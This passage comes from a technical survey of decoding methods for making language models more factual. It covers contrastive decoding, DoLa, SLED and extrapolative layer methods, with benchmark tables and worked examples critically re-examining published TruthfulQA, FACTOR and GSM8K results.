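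O'Brien and Lewis found a similar pattern in reasoning. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered LLaMA-65B's GSM8K score to 49.9%, although the 1.5-billion-parameter one had raised it. They then tried the 7-billion-parameter model at earlier stages of its training. After 130 billion tokens of training text, a tenth of the total, it made a good amateur and the score was 57.0%. Having the same number of parameters but less training, it shows that size matters mainly through what the amateur has learned. (The expert itself can also play the amateur if it gets a bad prompt.)

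*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compares several kinds of amateur for a different purpose, writing training text for other models. There too, an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) worked better than a smaller model or one with part of its attention mechanism randomly disabled.

This makes it difficult to choose an amateur for factual questions. The ideal amateur would not have learned exactly those facts that the expert ranks just below a falsehood. It would have learned the well-known facts, but would assign them no higher probability than the expert does. No single small model is likely to meet both conditions for every question.

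### More truthful answers and more refusals

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, used contrastive decoding as a baseline for their own method, which contrasts layers of a single model. With LLaMA-7B as the amateur, they obtained these results when the models wrote free answers to TruthfulQA (ordinary decoding first, then the contrast):

| Expert | Truthful | Informative | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
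| LLaMA-13B | 38.8% → 55.3% | 93.6% → 80.2% | 6.7% → 20.3% |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5% → 81.5% | 69.0% → 45.0% | 38.1% → 62.7% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2% → 75.0% | 84.5% → 57.9% | 19.1% → 44.6% |

For LLaMA-33B, truthful answers rose by 19.0 points and refusals by 24.6. Refusals count as truthful, so the extra ones could account for the whole gain. They could also account for the whole gain for LLaMA-65B, and nearly all of it for LLaMA-13B.

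Chuang and colleagues suggest that the refusals occur because LLaMA-33B follows instructions better than LLaMA-7B. The prompt mentions "I have no comment" as a possible reply, so the contrast would amplify this behaviour along with any factual knowledge. The explanation fits the formula, which raises the scores of words that the expert is more likely to produce than the amateur.

Their combined score for truthfulness and informativeness is still higher with the contrast, at 36.7% against 31.7% for ordinary decoding with LLaMA-33B, but the two figures do not appear to be comparable. The 36.7% is exactly the product of the two percentages in the table, and the same calculation for ordinary decoding would give 43.1%. The printed 31.7% is almost the lowest possible share of answers with both properties, given the two percentages, which means that nearly all the uninformative answers were truthful.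 If that was also true with the contrast, only about 27% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The same estimate gives about 36% for LLaMA-13B, up from 32.4% with ordinary decoding, and 33% for LLaMA-65B, down from 34.8%. On this reading, the contrast did not consistently help.

Results on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where a model cannot refuse to answer, are consistent with this. MC1 fell from 28.3% to 24.4% for LLaMA-13B, rose from 31.7% to 33.0% for LLaMA-33B and fell from 30.8% to 29.3% for LLaMA-65B. Results on FACTOR were mixed, with changes ranging from −0.9 to +1.8 points.

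Contrastive decoding probably performed below its best in these tests. O'Brien and Lewis had found a 7-billion-parameter amateur too strong for reasoning, and all three experts in Chuang and colleagues' tests lost accuracy on GSM8K. A smaller amateur might have caused fewer refusals, or more if it was even worse at following the prompt. However, *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports the same trade of informativeness for truthfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the pattern is not confined to old base models.

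### The contrast as a prediction of a larger model

The group that proposed REAL sampling also offered a more exact account of why contrastive decoding works and when it fails. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the contrast gives the logits of a larger model that nobody has trained. The argument is easiest to follow if one rewrites the weighted form as

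z(i) = z_E(i) + β · (z_E(i) − z_A(i))

The bracket is the change in a token's logit from the amateur to the expert. The formula starts at the expert and adds a further β times that change. Suppose that the logit of every token changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Then z(i) lies on the same straight line, at a size S given by

log S = log S_E + β · (log S_E − log S_A)

where S_E and S_A are the sizes of the expert and the amateur. For a 65-billion-parameter expert, a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur and β = 0.5, S is about 430 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues write the contrast with a temperature T for the amateur instead of β. Apart from an overall scale, the two versions are the same when T = 1 + 1/β, and the proof requires T to be above 1. The original log ratio has T = 1 and corresponds to an infinitely large β, so the theorem does not cover it.

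This account explains several of the earlier findings. A smaller amateur gives a longer stretch of the line to extrapolate from. The account also explains why the two models should come from the same family and be trained on the same text. For example, if the amateur's training text mentions Biden much more often than the expert's does, the contrast will favour Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2021 to 2024.

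The method's weakness is its assumption that token predictions continue in a straight line from the weak model through the strong one to a larger model. A hypothetical 430-billion-parameter LLaMA should recall more facts than the 65-billion-parameter one, but using the contrast to approximate it made LLaMA-65B slightly worse at TriviaQA. Presumably, the predictions for many of the tokens that matter for recall do not follow a straight line as models grow.

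Chang and colleagues call one common failure "obvious blindness". Their example is a question whose clues point clearly to bees. The amateur already gives "Bees" a high logit, so the expert's logit can be only slightly higher. "Invertebrates" is a rarer word, and the amateur gives it a very low logit while the expert gives it a moderate one. Extrapolating from the amateur's logits through the expert's therefore ranks "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates do not fit the clues. The invented example of Paris and Lyon has the same structure. The plausibility constraint helps only if the expert gives the rarer answer a low probability, and a stricter constraint reduces diversity.

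### Asymptotic Probability Decoding

Chang and colleagues' Asymptotic Probability Decoding replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off, and fits it to probabilities instead of logits. It also uses models between the amateur and the expert in size. If the probability of "Bees" rises steadily with model size, and the probability of "Invertebrates" also rises but stays lower, the curves can predict that "Bees" will still be more probable in a very large model.

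For each token, the predicted probability at size s, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

p(s) = p∞ + a · exp(−max(0, b · (s − d)))

Here p∞ is the probability in an infinitely large model, and a, b and d are positive numbers that set the curve's shape. Since this curve can only fall, the method replaces p with 1 − p for tokens whose probability rises with size.

Fitting curves while generating text would be slow, so Chang and colleagues did it in advance. They ran every model in a family on a million lines of Wikipedia and recorded the probabilities of the expert's top 20 tokens and a few others. They then adjusted the amateur's weights so that contrasting it with the expert yields a plausible p∞. During this training, a small network fits a curve to the recorded probabilities that ends at the proposed p∞, and a poor fit leads to a correction of the amateur. The adjusted amateur then replaces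 the original, and generation takes no more computation than ordinary contrastive decoding.

On FactualityPrompts, Chang and colleagues used top-p sampling from at most 20 tokens at each step. Ordinary contrastive decoding already did fairly well on Pythia 6.9B. Its named-entity error was 40.9% at p = 0.6, compared with 43.3% for plain sampling at p = 0.8, and its text was more diverse. Contrastive decoding may suit open-ended text better than trivia questions, because a continuation can be true without containing the most obvious fact.

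The new method improved on this, but by different amounts in the two families:

| Expert and method, p = 0.6 | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity (distinct two-word sequences) | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, contrastive | 40.9% | 6.0% | 39.6% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B, asymptotic | 40.0% | 6.6% | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| OPT-6.7B, contrastive | 36.0% | 11.7% | 36.1% | 2.5% |
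| OPT-6.7B, asymptotic | 32.3% | 13.4% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The gain on OPT was substantial, but severe repetition roughly doubled. Chang and colleagues take the weaker results of ordinary contrastive decoding on OPT as a sign that the straight line fits OPT models less well.

They also tested commonsense questions, measuring both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer. Pythia 6.9B got 65.8% right on CommonsenseQA, 67.1% with ordinary contrastive decoding and 68.5% with the new method, while the larger Pythia 12B got 66.0%. QASC is more informative about the theory because one version is made easier by supplying relevant facts with each question. On that version, accuracy was 86.2% with the ordinary contrast and 87.4% with the new method, and the correct answers became noticeably more probable. Without the supplied facts, the two methods did about equally well (63.3% and 63.2%).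 This pattern would be expected if the new method mainly repairs errors on obvious answers.

These scores somewhat overstate how well both methods work, because Chang and colleagues report the best T for each dataset and omit questions whose correct answer was outside the expert's top 20 tokens. The method also needs several models of different sizes trained on the same text, and Chang and colleagues had to tune one of its training settings for each model family. All the models were small by current standards, and they are unsure whether the curve would fit instruction-tuned models.

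### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work on contrastive decoding has aims other than factuality. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) combines several amateur models, each of which could capture a different fault, but tests them on the old GPT-2 and OPT families and scores the text for diversity, coherence and style.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used newer models and worked on speed in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, but they also measured how much the two models in a contrast disagree. They paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a 1-billion-parameter Llama and with its own base version, and Qwen3-8B with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. At each position in texts from GSM8K and MMLU, they took the token that the contrast ranked first and compared its probabilities under the expert and the amateur. The two probabilities differed by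 less than a factor of e, or about 2.7, at 81.1% of positions. With β = 0.5, such a difference changes a token's weight by a factor of less than 1.65.

So at most positions, the contrast has little effect on which token is chosen. It could still make an answer more factual, since that may depend on a single name or date. But Liu and colleagues' figures pool all kinds of tokens, so they can't be used to tell whether the stronger disagreements fall on names and dates or, as the GSM8K results from 2023 suggest, on the steps of an argument.

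## Contrasting a model's final layer with its earlier layers

Contrastive decoding needs a second model with suitable weaknesses, and such a model can be hard to find. Chuang and colleagues removed that requirement in DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers"), which compares a model's final prediction with a less developed one from an earlier layer of the same model. DoLa is meant to promote facts that the model has learned but ranks too low, without extra training or a supplied document.

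### Reading a prediction from an earlier layer

The usual kind of language model, a transformer, represents each position in a text as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and LLaMA-65B has 80. Layer l adds an update F_l to the vector h:

h(l + 1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector to bring its numbers to a standard scale, then multiplies it by a matrix W, the output head. The product contains one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

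The vectors have the same length at every layer, so the output head also accepts a vector from halfway through the stack. A softmax then gives a full set of next-token probabilities for that layer:

q_l = softmax(Norm(h(l)) · W)

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced this technique and called it the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it amounts to setting all the remaining layers' updates to zero.

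On GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right type, and later ones gave better guesses. After "model with 175", for example, the top token was "million" in some layers and a comma in the final layer, while the correct token was "billion". nostalgebraist suggests that the lens works because each layer only adds to the vector and training discourages large weights, so the prediction tends to change a little at a time.

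The logit lens works badly on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did, and others less. Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a small trained correction for each layer, which makes the early predictions match the final layer's more closely.

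DoLa applies the model's output head to early layers without correction, which could cause errors. If an early layer always gives a certain token too little probability, contrasting with that layer will raise the token's probability everywhere, whether or not the token is correct.

### How DoLa chooses a token

Chuang and colleagues call the final layer the mature layer and the earlier one the premature layer. They divide the layers into two to four groups, or buckets, and choose the premature layer from one bucket for each task. LLaMA-7B has two buckets, layers 0 to 15 and layers 16 to 31. Layer 0 is the word embedding, a token's vector before the model has processed any context. To save computation, they consider only even-numbered layers, which leaves eight candidates per bucket.

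At each position, DoLa computes the probabilities q_j for every candidate layer j and measures how far they are from the final probabilities q_N. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(q_N, q_j) = ½ Σ q_N(i) log(q_N(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σ q_j(i) log(q_j(i)/m(i))

Here m(i) is the average of q_N(i) and q_j(i), and the sums run over the vocabulary. The divergence ranges from zero, when the two distributions are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when they have no token in common. The candidate layer with the largest divergence becomes the premature layer, M.

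Each token then gets the score

score(i) = log q_N(i) − log q_M(i)

as long as it passes the plausibility constraint, which DoLa applies to the final layer's probabilities with α = 0.1. A last softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are simply the ratios q_N(i)/q_M(i) rescaled to sum to one. This is the original log ratio from contrastive decoding, without the extra weight that O'Brien and Lewis gave to the expert's own preferences.

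For generated text, Chuang and colleagues also apply a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

### An example with two candidate layers

Suppose the model is completing the sentence about the capital of Washington State, and only three cities have any probability. The figures are invented. Layers A and B are the candidates:

| Token | Final layer | Layer A | Layer B | Contrast with A | Contrast with B |
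|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| "Olympia" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| "Tacoma" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Layer A has a divergence of 0.077 from the final layer and layer B only 0.003, so DoLa selects A. Olympia's probability is four times as high in the final layer as in A, while the other two cities' probabilities are lower. All three pass the constraint's cut-off of 0.05, and Olympia moves from second place to first with a probability of 0.77.

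Contrasting with layer B would also rank Olympia first, but only narrowly, and would more than double Tacoma's probability. When two layers nearly agree, every ratio is close to one, so the contrast removes most of the difference in probability between likely and unlikely tokens. This is a good reason to pick a layer that differs from the final one.

Selecting the layer that differs most from the final one can also favor a wrong answer. Suppose a third candidate layer gave Seattle 0.10, Olympia 0.60 and Tacoma 0.30. Its divergence would be 0.109, so DoLa would select it instead of A. The contrast would then give Seattle 0.83 and Olympia 0.11, because probability shifted from Olympia, the right answer, to Seattle between that layer and the final one, and DoLa amplifies the shift.

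Hugging Face's published code does not match the formula exactly. It measures the divergence from the average to each layer instead of from each layer to the average. In the table's example, this gives 0.087 for A and 0.003 for B, so the choice is the same, but the two measures could select different layers in other cases.

### Do facts appear in the later layers?

DoLa helps in the example because the invented figures have the model adding the fact in its later layers, the earlier layers favouring a plausible falsehood, and the layer that diverges most from the final layer being one that favours the falsehood. Any of these assumptions could be wrong even if the others hold.

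Chuang and colleagues argue that facts enter a model's predictions in its later layers. They cite earlier research that located factual knowledge in particular layers, and add measurements on LLaMA-7B. When the model generated a sentence saying that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year were still changing in the last few layers. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, had stopped changing by the middle layers.

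They then ran the model on about 3,250 examples from a dataset with labelled names, and recorded which layer differed most from the final one. That layer was in the upper half of the model for 59% of tokens in names and 22% of other tokens. For the other tokens, it was usually layer 0. The model processed existing text instead of generating its own, so some of the labels did not fit what it was predicting.

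Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a similar pattern in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used the tuned lens, which avoids some of the logit lens's errors. Function words and punctuation appeared earliest, and nouns and verbs later. When a correct answer had several tokens, as "New York City" does, the first token needed more layers than the later ones.

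However, predictions can also change in late layers when no fact is involved. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 settled on the word "plasma" only in its very last layers, although it only had to copy the word from earlier in the text. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the first layer's top predictions but only about a third of the final layer's, so names may appear late simply because they are rare. If so, a wrong name would appear as late as the right one.

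### Do earlier layers favour plausible falsehoods?

The evidence for this premise is weaker. Chuang and colleagues illustrate it with the Washington question, in which Seattle's probability stays high throughout the layers while Olympia's rises. One example cannot show how often a false answer leads in the earlier layers.

Multiple-choice tests by Gupta and colleagues provide some support. The valid answer letters rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the model, and the model chose among them later. The researchers confirmed this without a lens by copying vectors from a sentiment task into an exam question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when the vectors came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from a later one. However, an exam question lists its options, unlike an ordinary question about a capital.

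Other results count against the premise. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers start to rise at the same layer, and that with corrected scoring, DoLa did little to improve most of the ten models tested. DoLa also works poorly in languages other than English. *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues) attributes this to early layers predicting in a different language from the final output. When this happens, the contrast between layers partly reflects a difference in language rather than in factual knowledge.

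Chuang and colleagues also contrasted LLaMA-7B's final layer with layer 0 alone, which has no information about the question beyond the latest token and so cannot hold a plausible false answer. MC1 on TruthfulQA still rose from 25.6% to 31.6%, nearly as much as with full DoLa (32.2%). Most of DoLa's gain on MC1 therefore did not depend on the mechanism in the Seattle example.

### Results on LLaMA

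The main claim in Chuang and colleagues' abstract is a gain of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA. It refers to free answers that are both truthful and informative, as judged by fine-tuned GPT-3 models. These are the results for ordinary greedy decoding, followed by DoLa:

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
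| LLaMA-13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

These combined scores are consistent with the share of answers that have both properties, so the two decoding methods seem comparable here. The combined scores for contrastive decoding are instead products of the first two columns.

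Much of the gain on the larger models came from fewer refusals. LLaMA-33B had the largest rise in the combined score, 17.4 points, but its share of false answers also rose, from 37.5% to 43.6%. In one example, the model was asked about the effects of red shoes. Without DoLa, it replied "I have no comment". With DoLa, it claimed that red shoes make it more difficult to hide, which the judge marked as false.

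Fewer refusals explain only part of the improvement, because DoLa also made informative answers more likely to be true. The proportion of informative answers that were true, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of informative answers, rose from 28% to 42% for LLaMA-7B, from 35% to 47% for LLaMA-13B, from 46% to 53% for LLaMA-33B and from 41% to 52% for LLaMA-65B. Some of the corrections are also the kind DoLa is meant to make. For example, when asked when the Declaration of Independence was signed, LLaMA-33B answered July 4, 1776 with greedy decoding and August 2, the correct date, with DoLa.

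DoLa's results are less favourable on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. LLaMA-65B's MC2 score rose from 46.9% to 64.6%, but its MC1 score rose only from 30.8% to 31.1%. Of the four models, only LLaMA-7B gained more than a point on MC1, and LLaMA-33B lost 1.2 points. MC2 depends on the scale of the scores, and for this test Chuang and colleagues left out the last softmax because doing so raised the results. On LLaMA-7B, restoring it lowered DoLa's MC2 from 63.8% to 52.2%, still well above the 40.6% for ordinary scoring.

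Gains on the other benchmarks were smaller. StrategyQA consists of questions that require the model to combine several facts:

| Model | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3% → 62.0% | 58.6% → 62.2% | 60.1% → 64.1% | 10.8% → 10.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.1% → 62.5% | 62.6% → 66.2% | 66.6% → 67.6% | 16.7% → 18.0% |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8% → 65.4% | 69.5% → 70.3% | 69.9% → 72.1% | 33.8% → 35.5% |
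| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% → 66.2% | 72.2% → 72.4% | 70.5% → 72.9% | 51.2% → 54.0% |

DoLa improved 15 of the 16 scores, all except LLaMA-7B's on GSM8K. Several of the differences are small enough to be chance, but so many improvements are hard to attribute to chance alone. Chuang and colleagues also tested MPT-7B, a base model from another developer. DoLa raised its combined TruthfulQA score from 26.6% to 46.0%, while its scores on FACTOR, StrategyQA and GSM8K changed by between −0.3 and +3.3 points.

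In a test of chat answers, GPT-4 rated the answers with DoLa higher, most clearly for LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B. These ratings are weak evidence about facts. On the number of atoms in a grain of salt, GPT-4 gave the DoLa answer 8 out of 10 and called it more accurate than the ordinary one, which got 4. The DoLa answer was 7 × 10^25. For the mass that the answer itself assumed, 0.018 grams, the correct number is about 4 × 10^20, so the answer was too high by a factor of nearly 200,000. (The ordinary answer, 10^11, was also badly wrong.)

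### Repetition and speed

DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences, particularly in long chains of reasoning. A repetition penalty improved its results on StrategyQA and GSM8K but made ordinary decoding worse, so a fair comparison requires setting the penalty separately for each method. Hugging Face's code prints a warning if a user runs DoLa with a penalty below 1.2.

The method adds little computation because the model already runs all its layers. The extra work is mainly applying the output head to the candidate layers. Decoding took 1 to 8 percent longer across the four models. The time per token rose from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds on LLaMA-7B and from 321.6 to 324.9 milliseconds on LLaMA-65B. Memory use rose by about one percentage point on LLaMA-7B and by less on the larger models.

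### Choosing the layers

Chuang and colleagues used the divergence only to pick a layer within a bucket, and they picked the bucket using validation data. For TruthfulQA, they split the questions into two parts, chose the bucket with the best MC3 score on one part and tested it on the other. For FACTOR, they used the news and Wikipedia items as the two parts. For GSM8K and StrategyQA, they chose the bucket using a held-out tenth of GSM8K's training problems.

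At every model size, the highest layers worked best for the contrast on TruthfulQA, and the lowest worked best on FACTOR and GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of text. TruthfulQA has short answers in which a few key words determine whether the answer is true, and the predictions for those words are still changing in the upper layers. FACTOR has long sentences full of ordinary words, on which the upper layers already agree with the final layer, so the contrast has the same flattening effect as layer B in the example. Early layers differ enough from the final layer to avoid this.

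Contrasting with an early layer may also be safer because it changes the output less. If the early layer's probabilities are nearly equal for all tokens, dividing by them barely changes the final layer's ranking. Hugging Face's code makes this more likely because it applies the output head to the early vectors without normalizing them. If a vector's numbers are small, its logits are close to zero and its probabilities are almost equal. With a low bucket, DoLa may therefore often stay close to ordinary decoding.

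Users have to guess which bucket of layers to use from the kind of answer they expect. Hugging Face's instructions recommend "high" layers for short answers and "low" layers for long-answer reasoning. A long factual answer contains both key facts and many ordinary words, so neither setting suits all of it.

To test whether the divergence is a good way to choose a layer within a bucket, Chuang and colleagues chose layers at random instead. On FACTOR, random layers lowered the scores of the three larger models by 1.5 to 7.8 points compared with ordinary decoding. They raised LLaMA-7B's scores by 1.0 and 1.7 points, but DoLa raised them by more than 3.5.

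This shows that choosing the layer at random makes larger models perform worse, but not that choosing it by divergence gives the best layer for each token. A single fixed layer, chosen on validation data, did better than DoLa in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR. The fixed layers were all among the lowest ten. Random switching may do harm simply because different layers give ratios of different sizes, which adds noise when a test sums scores over a whole sentence.

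On StrategyQA and GSM8K, DoLa beat the fixed layer in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was LLaMA-13B on GSM8K, where DoLa scored 18.0% and the fixed layer scored 19.5%. Choosing a fixed layer also takes 16 to 40 validation runs, compared with two to four for DoLa, and the best layer can change with the validation sample. For LLaMA-7B, it was layer 10 on one sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 on another. In practice, the divergence therefore helps by making the exact choice of layer less critical.

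### Failure on a small model

DoLa failed on GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters. Its FACTOR accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia, both below the 25% expected from guessing. All three multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA also fell.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that a small model learns too few facts for its layers to differ in a useful way. But if the layers were merely too similar, accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing, and on Wikipedia it was clearly below that.

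A technical problem may have contributed. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so applying the output head to layer 0 mostly returns the input token. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 from the candidates for MPT-7B, which has the same design, for this reason. If the GPT-2 test included layer 0, many of the contrasts would have been with a copy of the input token, and the result would show little about how small models store facts.

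## Other uses of intermediate layers

DoLa treats the final layer as the most reliable and, at every token, contrasts it with the one layer that diverges most from it. Later methods also use a model's intermediate layers, but each drops at least one of these choices.

Autocontrastive decoding, a precursor to DoLa, was meant to make open-ended text less repetitive rather than more factual. In *The Benefits of Bad Advice* (2023), Gera, Friedman and colleagues contrasted GPT-2's final layer with a lower one, and reported better text but also more hallucination. Hallucination may have increased because a model that repeats itself less makes more new claims, any of which can be false.

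### SLED: a direction estimated from all layers

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED* (short for "self logits evolution decoding"), use many early layers at once. Their premise is that the final layer's prediction is usually closer to the truth than the early ones. If so, the change in logits from an early layer to the final one shows roughly which way the truth lies, and a further step in that direction should help. The step is

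z_new = z_N − α · (p_N − p_latent)

Here z_N is the final logits, p_N is the resulting probabilities, and p_latent is an estimate of the probabilities a better-informed model would give. The term in brackets is the gradient of a standard measure of the distance between p_latent and p_N, so the formula is one step of gradient descent, applied to the logits instead of the weights. The method changes the logits of only the tokens with the highest final logits and excludes the other tokens. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) lists the number of tokens kept and the step size α as the method's main settings.

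To estimate p_latent, Zhang and colleagues compare the actual change in logits from each early layer with the change expected if a given token were certainly correct. The closer the match, the larger the token's share of the estimate. They average the estimates across the layers, giving more weight to layers with clearer matches.

In the Washington State example, the final layer gave Seattle 0.50, Olympia 0.40 and Tacoma 0.10, and layer A gave them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. Olympia gained most between the two layers, so an estimate from layer A alone puts nearly all its probability on Olympia. With α = 0.5, Olympia overtakes Seattle, with roughly 0.5 to Seattle's 0.4. DoLa, which discards the final layer's ranking, gave Olympia 0.77.

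SLED shares DoLa's main weakness. In the invented example, where an earlier layer gave Olympia a probability of 0.60 and Seattle 0.10, SLED would shift its estimate toward Seattle because Seattle's probability rose between that layer and the final one.

*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes SLED differently, as a weighted average of the predictions from all layers. In its example, a model should apply a 10% discount to six toys at 10 tokens each. After "6 x 10", the final layer favours "=", which leaves out the discount, but many intermediate layers favour "x", so averaging would help. Under the formula above, however, a layer that favours "x" more than the final layer does counts against "x". The explanation therefore does not fit the formula, although other layers may still have produced the correction.

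The abstract of *SLED* reports gains in factual accuracy of up to 20% over earlier decoding methods. Rashtchian and Juan test newer models as well, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and report gains of up to 16% on two difficult datasets, with decoding taking about 4% longer than with DoLa. Independent results are much weaker. In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran SLED as a baseline for their own method. The table gives results for greedy decoding first, then SLED. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

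| Model | MC1 | FACTOR, expert questions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 34.2% → 35.1% | 63.6% → 52.5% | 75.7% → 67.8% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 34.7% → 35.2% | 67.8% → 64.8% | 79.1% → 71.7% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 34.7% → 36.0% | 67.0% → 64.0% | 79.7% → 73.1% |

The gains on MC1 and the three-point losses on FACTOR, whose expert part has only 236 items, are small enough to be due to chance, but the losses on HellaSwag are consistent. Poor settings may explain some of these results. DoLa lost 11 to 23 points on FACTOR in the same tests, although Chuang and colleagues had found gains on other parts of that benchmark. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) describes the earlier SLED code as limited, and its SLED results come from an updated version, developed after contact with the SLED team and tuned separately for each model. Ordinary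 users may not get the published gains from a method that needs this much care.

### Extrapolating past the final layer

SLED and DoLa both rely on the final layer being the most developed. In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model's prediction may still be changing at the final layer. For each of the most probable tokens, they fit a straight line to its probability over roughly the last ten layers and use the line to estimate the probability about five layers past the final one.

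Suppose that between layers 23 and 32 of a 32-layer model, the probability of Olympia rises steadily from 0.13 to 0.40, while Seattle falls from 0.59 to 0.50 and Tacoma from 0.28 to 0.10. Extending these trends in straight lines to an imaginary layer 37 gives 0.55 for Olympia, 0.45 for Seattle and 0 for Tacoma. Asymptotic Probability Decoding extrapolates in a similar way, but from small models to larger ones.

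The extrapolation applies only to tokens whose probability rises or falls at every step between layers, and only when the last change differs sharply in size from the one before. The method then contrasts the result with an earlier layer, which it chooses by entropy instead of by divergence from the final layer. Das and colleagues use the layer with the lowest entropy for TruthfulQA and the layer with the highest entropy for the other tests.

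These are their results for DoLa, followed by extrapolative decoding:

| Model | MC1 | Truthful and informative | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32.2% → 36.1% | 40.8% → 42.2% | 62.2% → 63.1% | 64.1% → 64.8% | 10.5% → 11.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.9% → 32.1% | 44.6% → 47.0% | 66.2% → 66.7% | 67.6% → 68.6% | 18.0% → 19.3% |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.5% → 29.9% | 49.1% → 50.3% | 70.3% → 70.8% | 72.1% → 74.3% | 35.5% → 38.4% |
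| LLaMA-65B | 31.1% → 32.4% | 49.2% → 51.4% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 72.9% → 73.2% | 54.0% → 54.6% |

Nineteen of the 20 scores rise, mostly by one or two points. The exception, LLaMA-33B's MC1, ends up below the 31.7% it had with ordinary scoring.

The ablations on LLaMA-7B give only modest support to the idea that the final layer is unfinished. Extrapolation without any contrast raised MC1 from 25.6% to 26.8%, which could be chance. Adding extrapolation to DoLa raised its score from 32.2% to 34.3%, and choosing the layer by entropy without extrapolation gave 32.7%. Extrapolating every token, including those with erratic probabilities, lowered the full method's score from 36.1% to 30.5%. Accuracy also dropped quickly when the extrapolation went too far past the final layer.

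The entropy rule requires a user to know the type of question in advance. On TruthfulQA, using the highest-entropy layer instead of the lowest-entropy one reduced MC1 to 30.2%, below DoLa's score. Das and colleagues justify choosing the layer differently for TruthfulQA by calling its questions open-ended and those of the other datasets factual. But they set the rule for whole datasets, and many questions are not clearly one type or the other.

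*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) also fits lines across layers, but to logits instead of probabilities. It reports gains over the baseline of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

### Choosing the layer by attention

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps DoLa's contrast and changes only how the layer is chosen. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens using weights that sum to one for each head. Averaging these weights across heads shows where the layer's attention goes. Sakai and colleagues tried three rules, which pick the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, is most evenly spread, or is most concentrated.

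They tested ten models, on multiple-choice benchmarks only. These are the TruthfulQA scores of three of the models, in percent:

| Model and score | Ordinary | DoLa | Most different | Most spread | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, MC1 | 25.3 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, MC2 | 40.4 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, MC3 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
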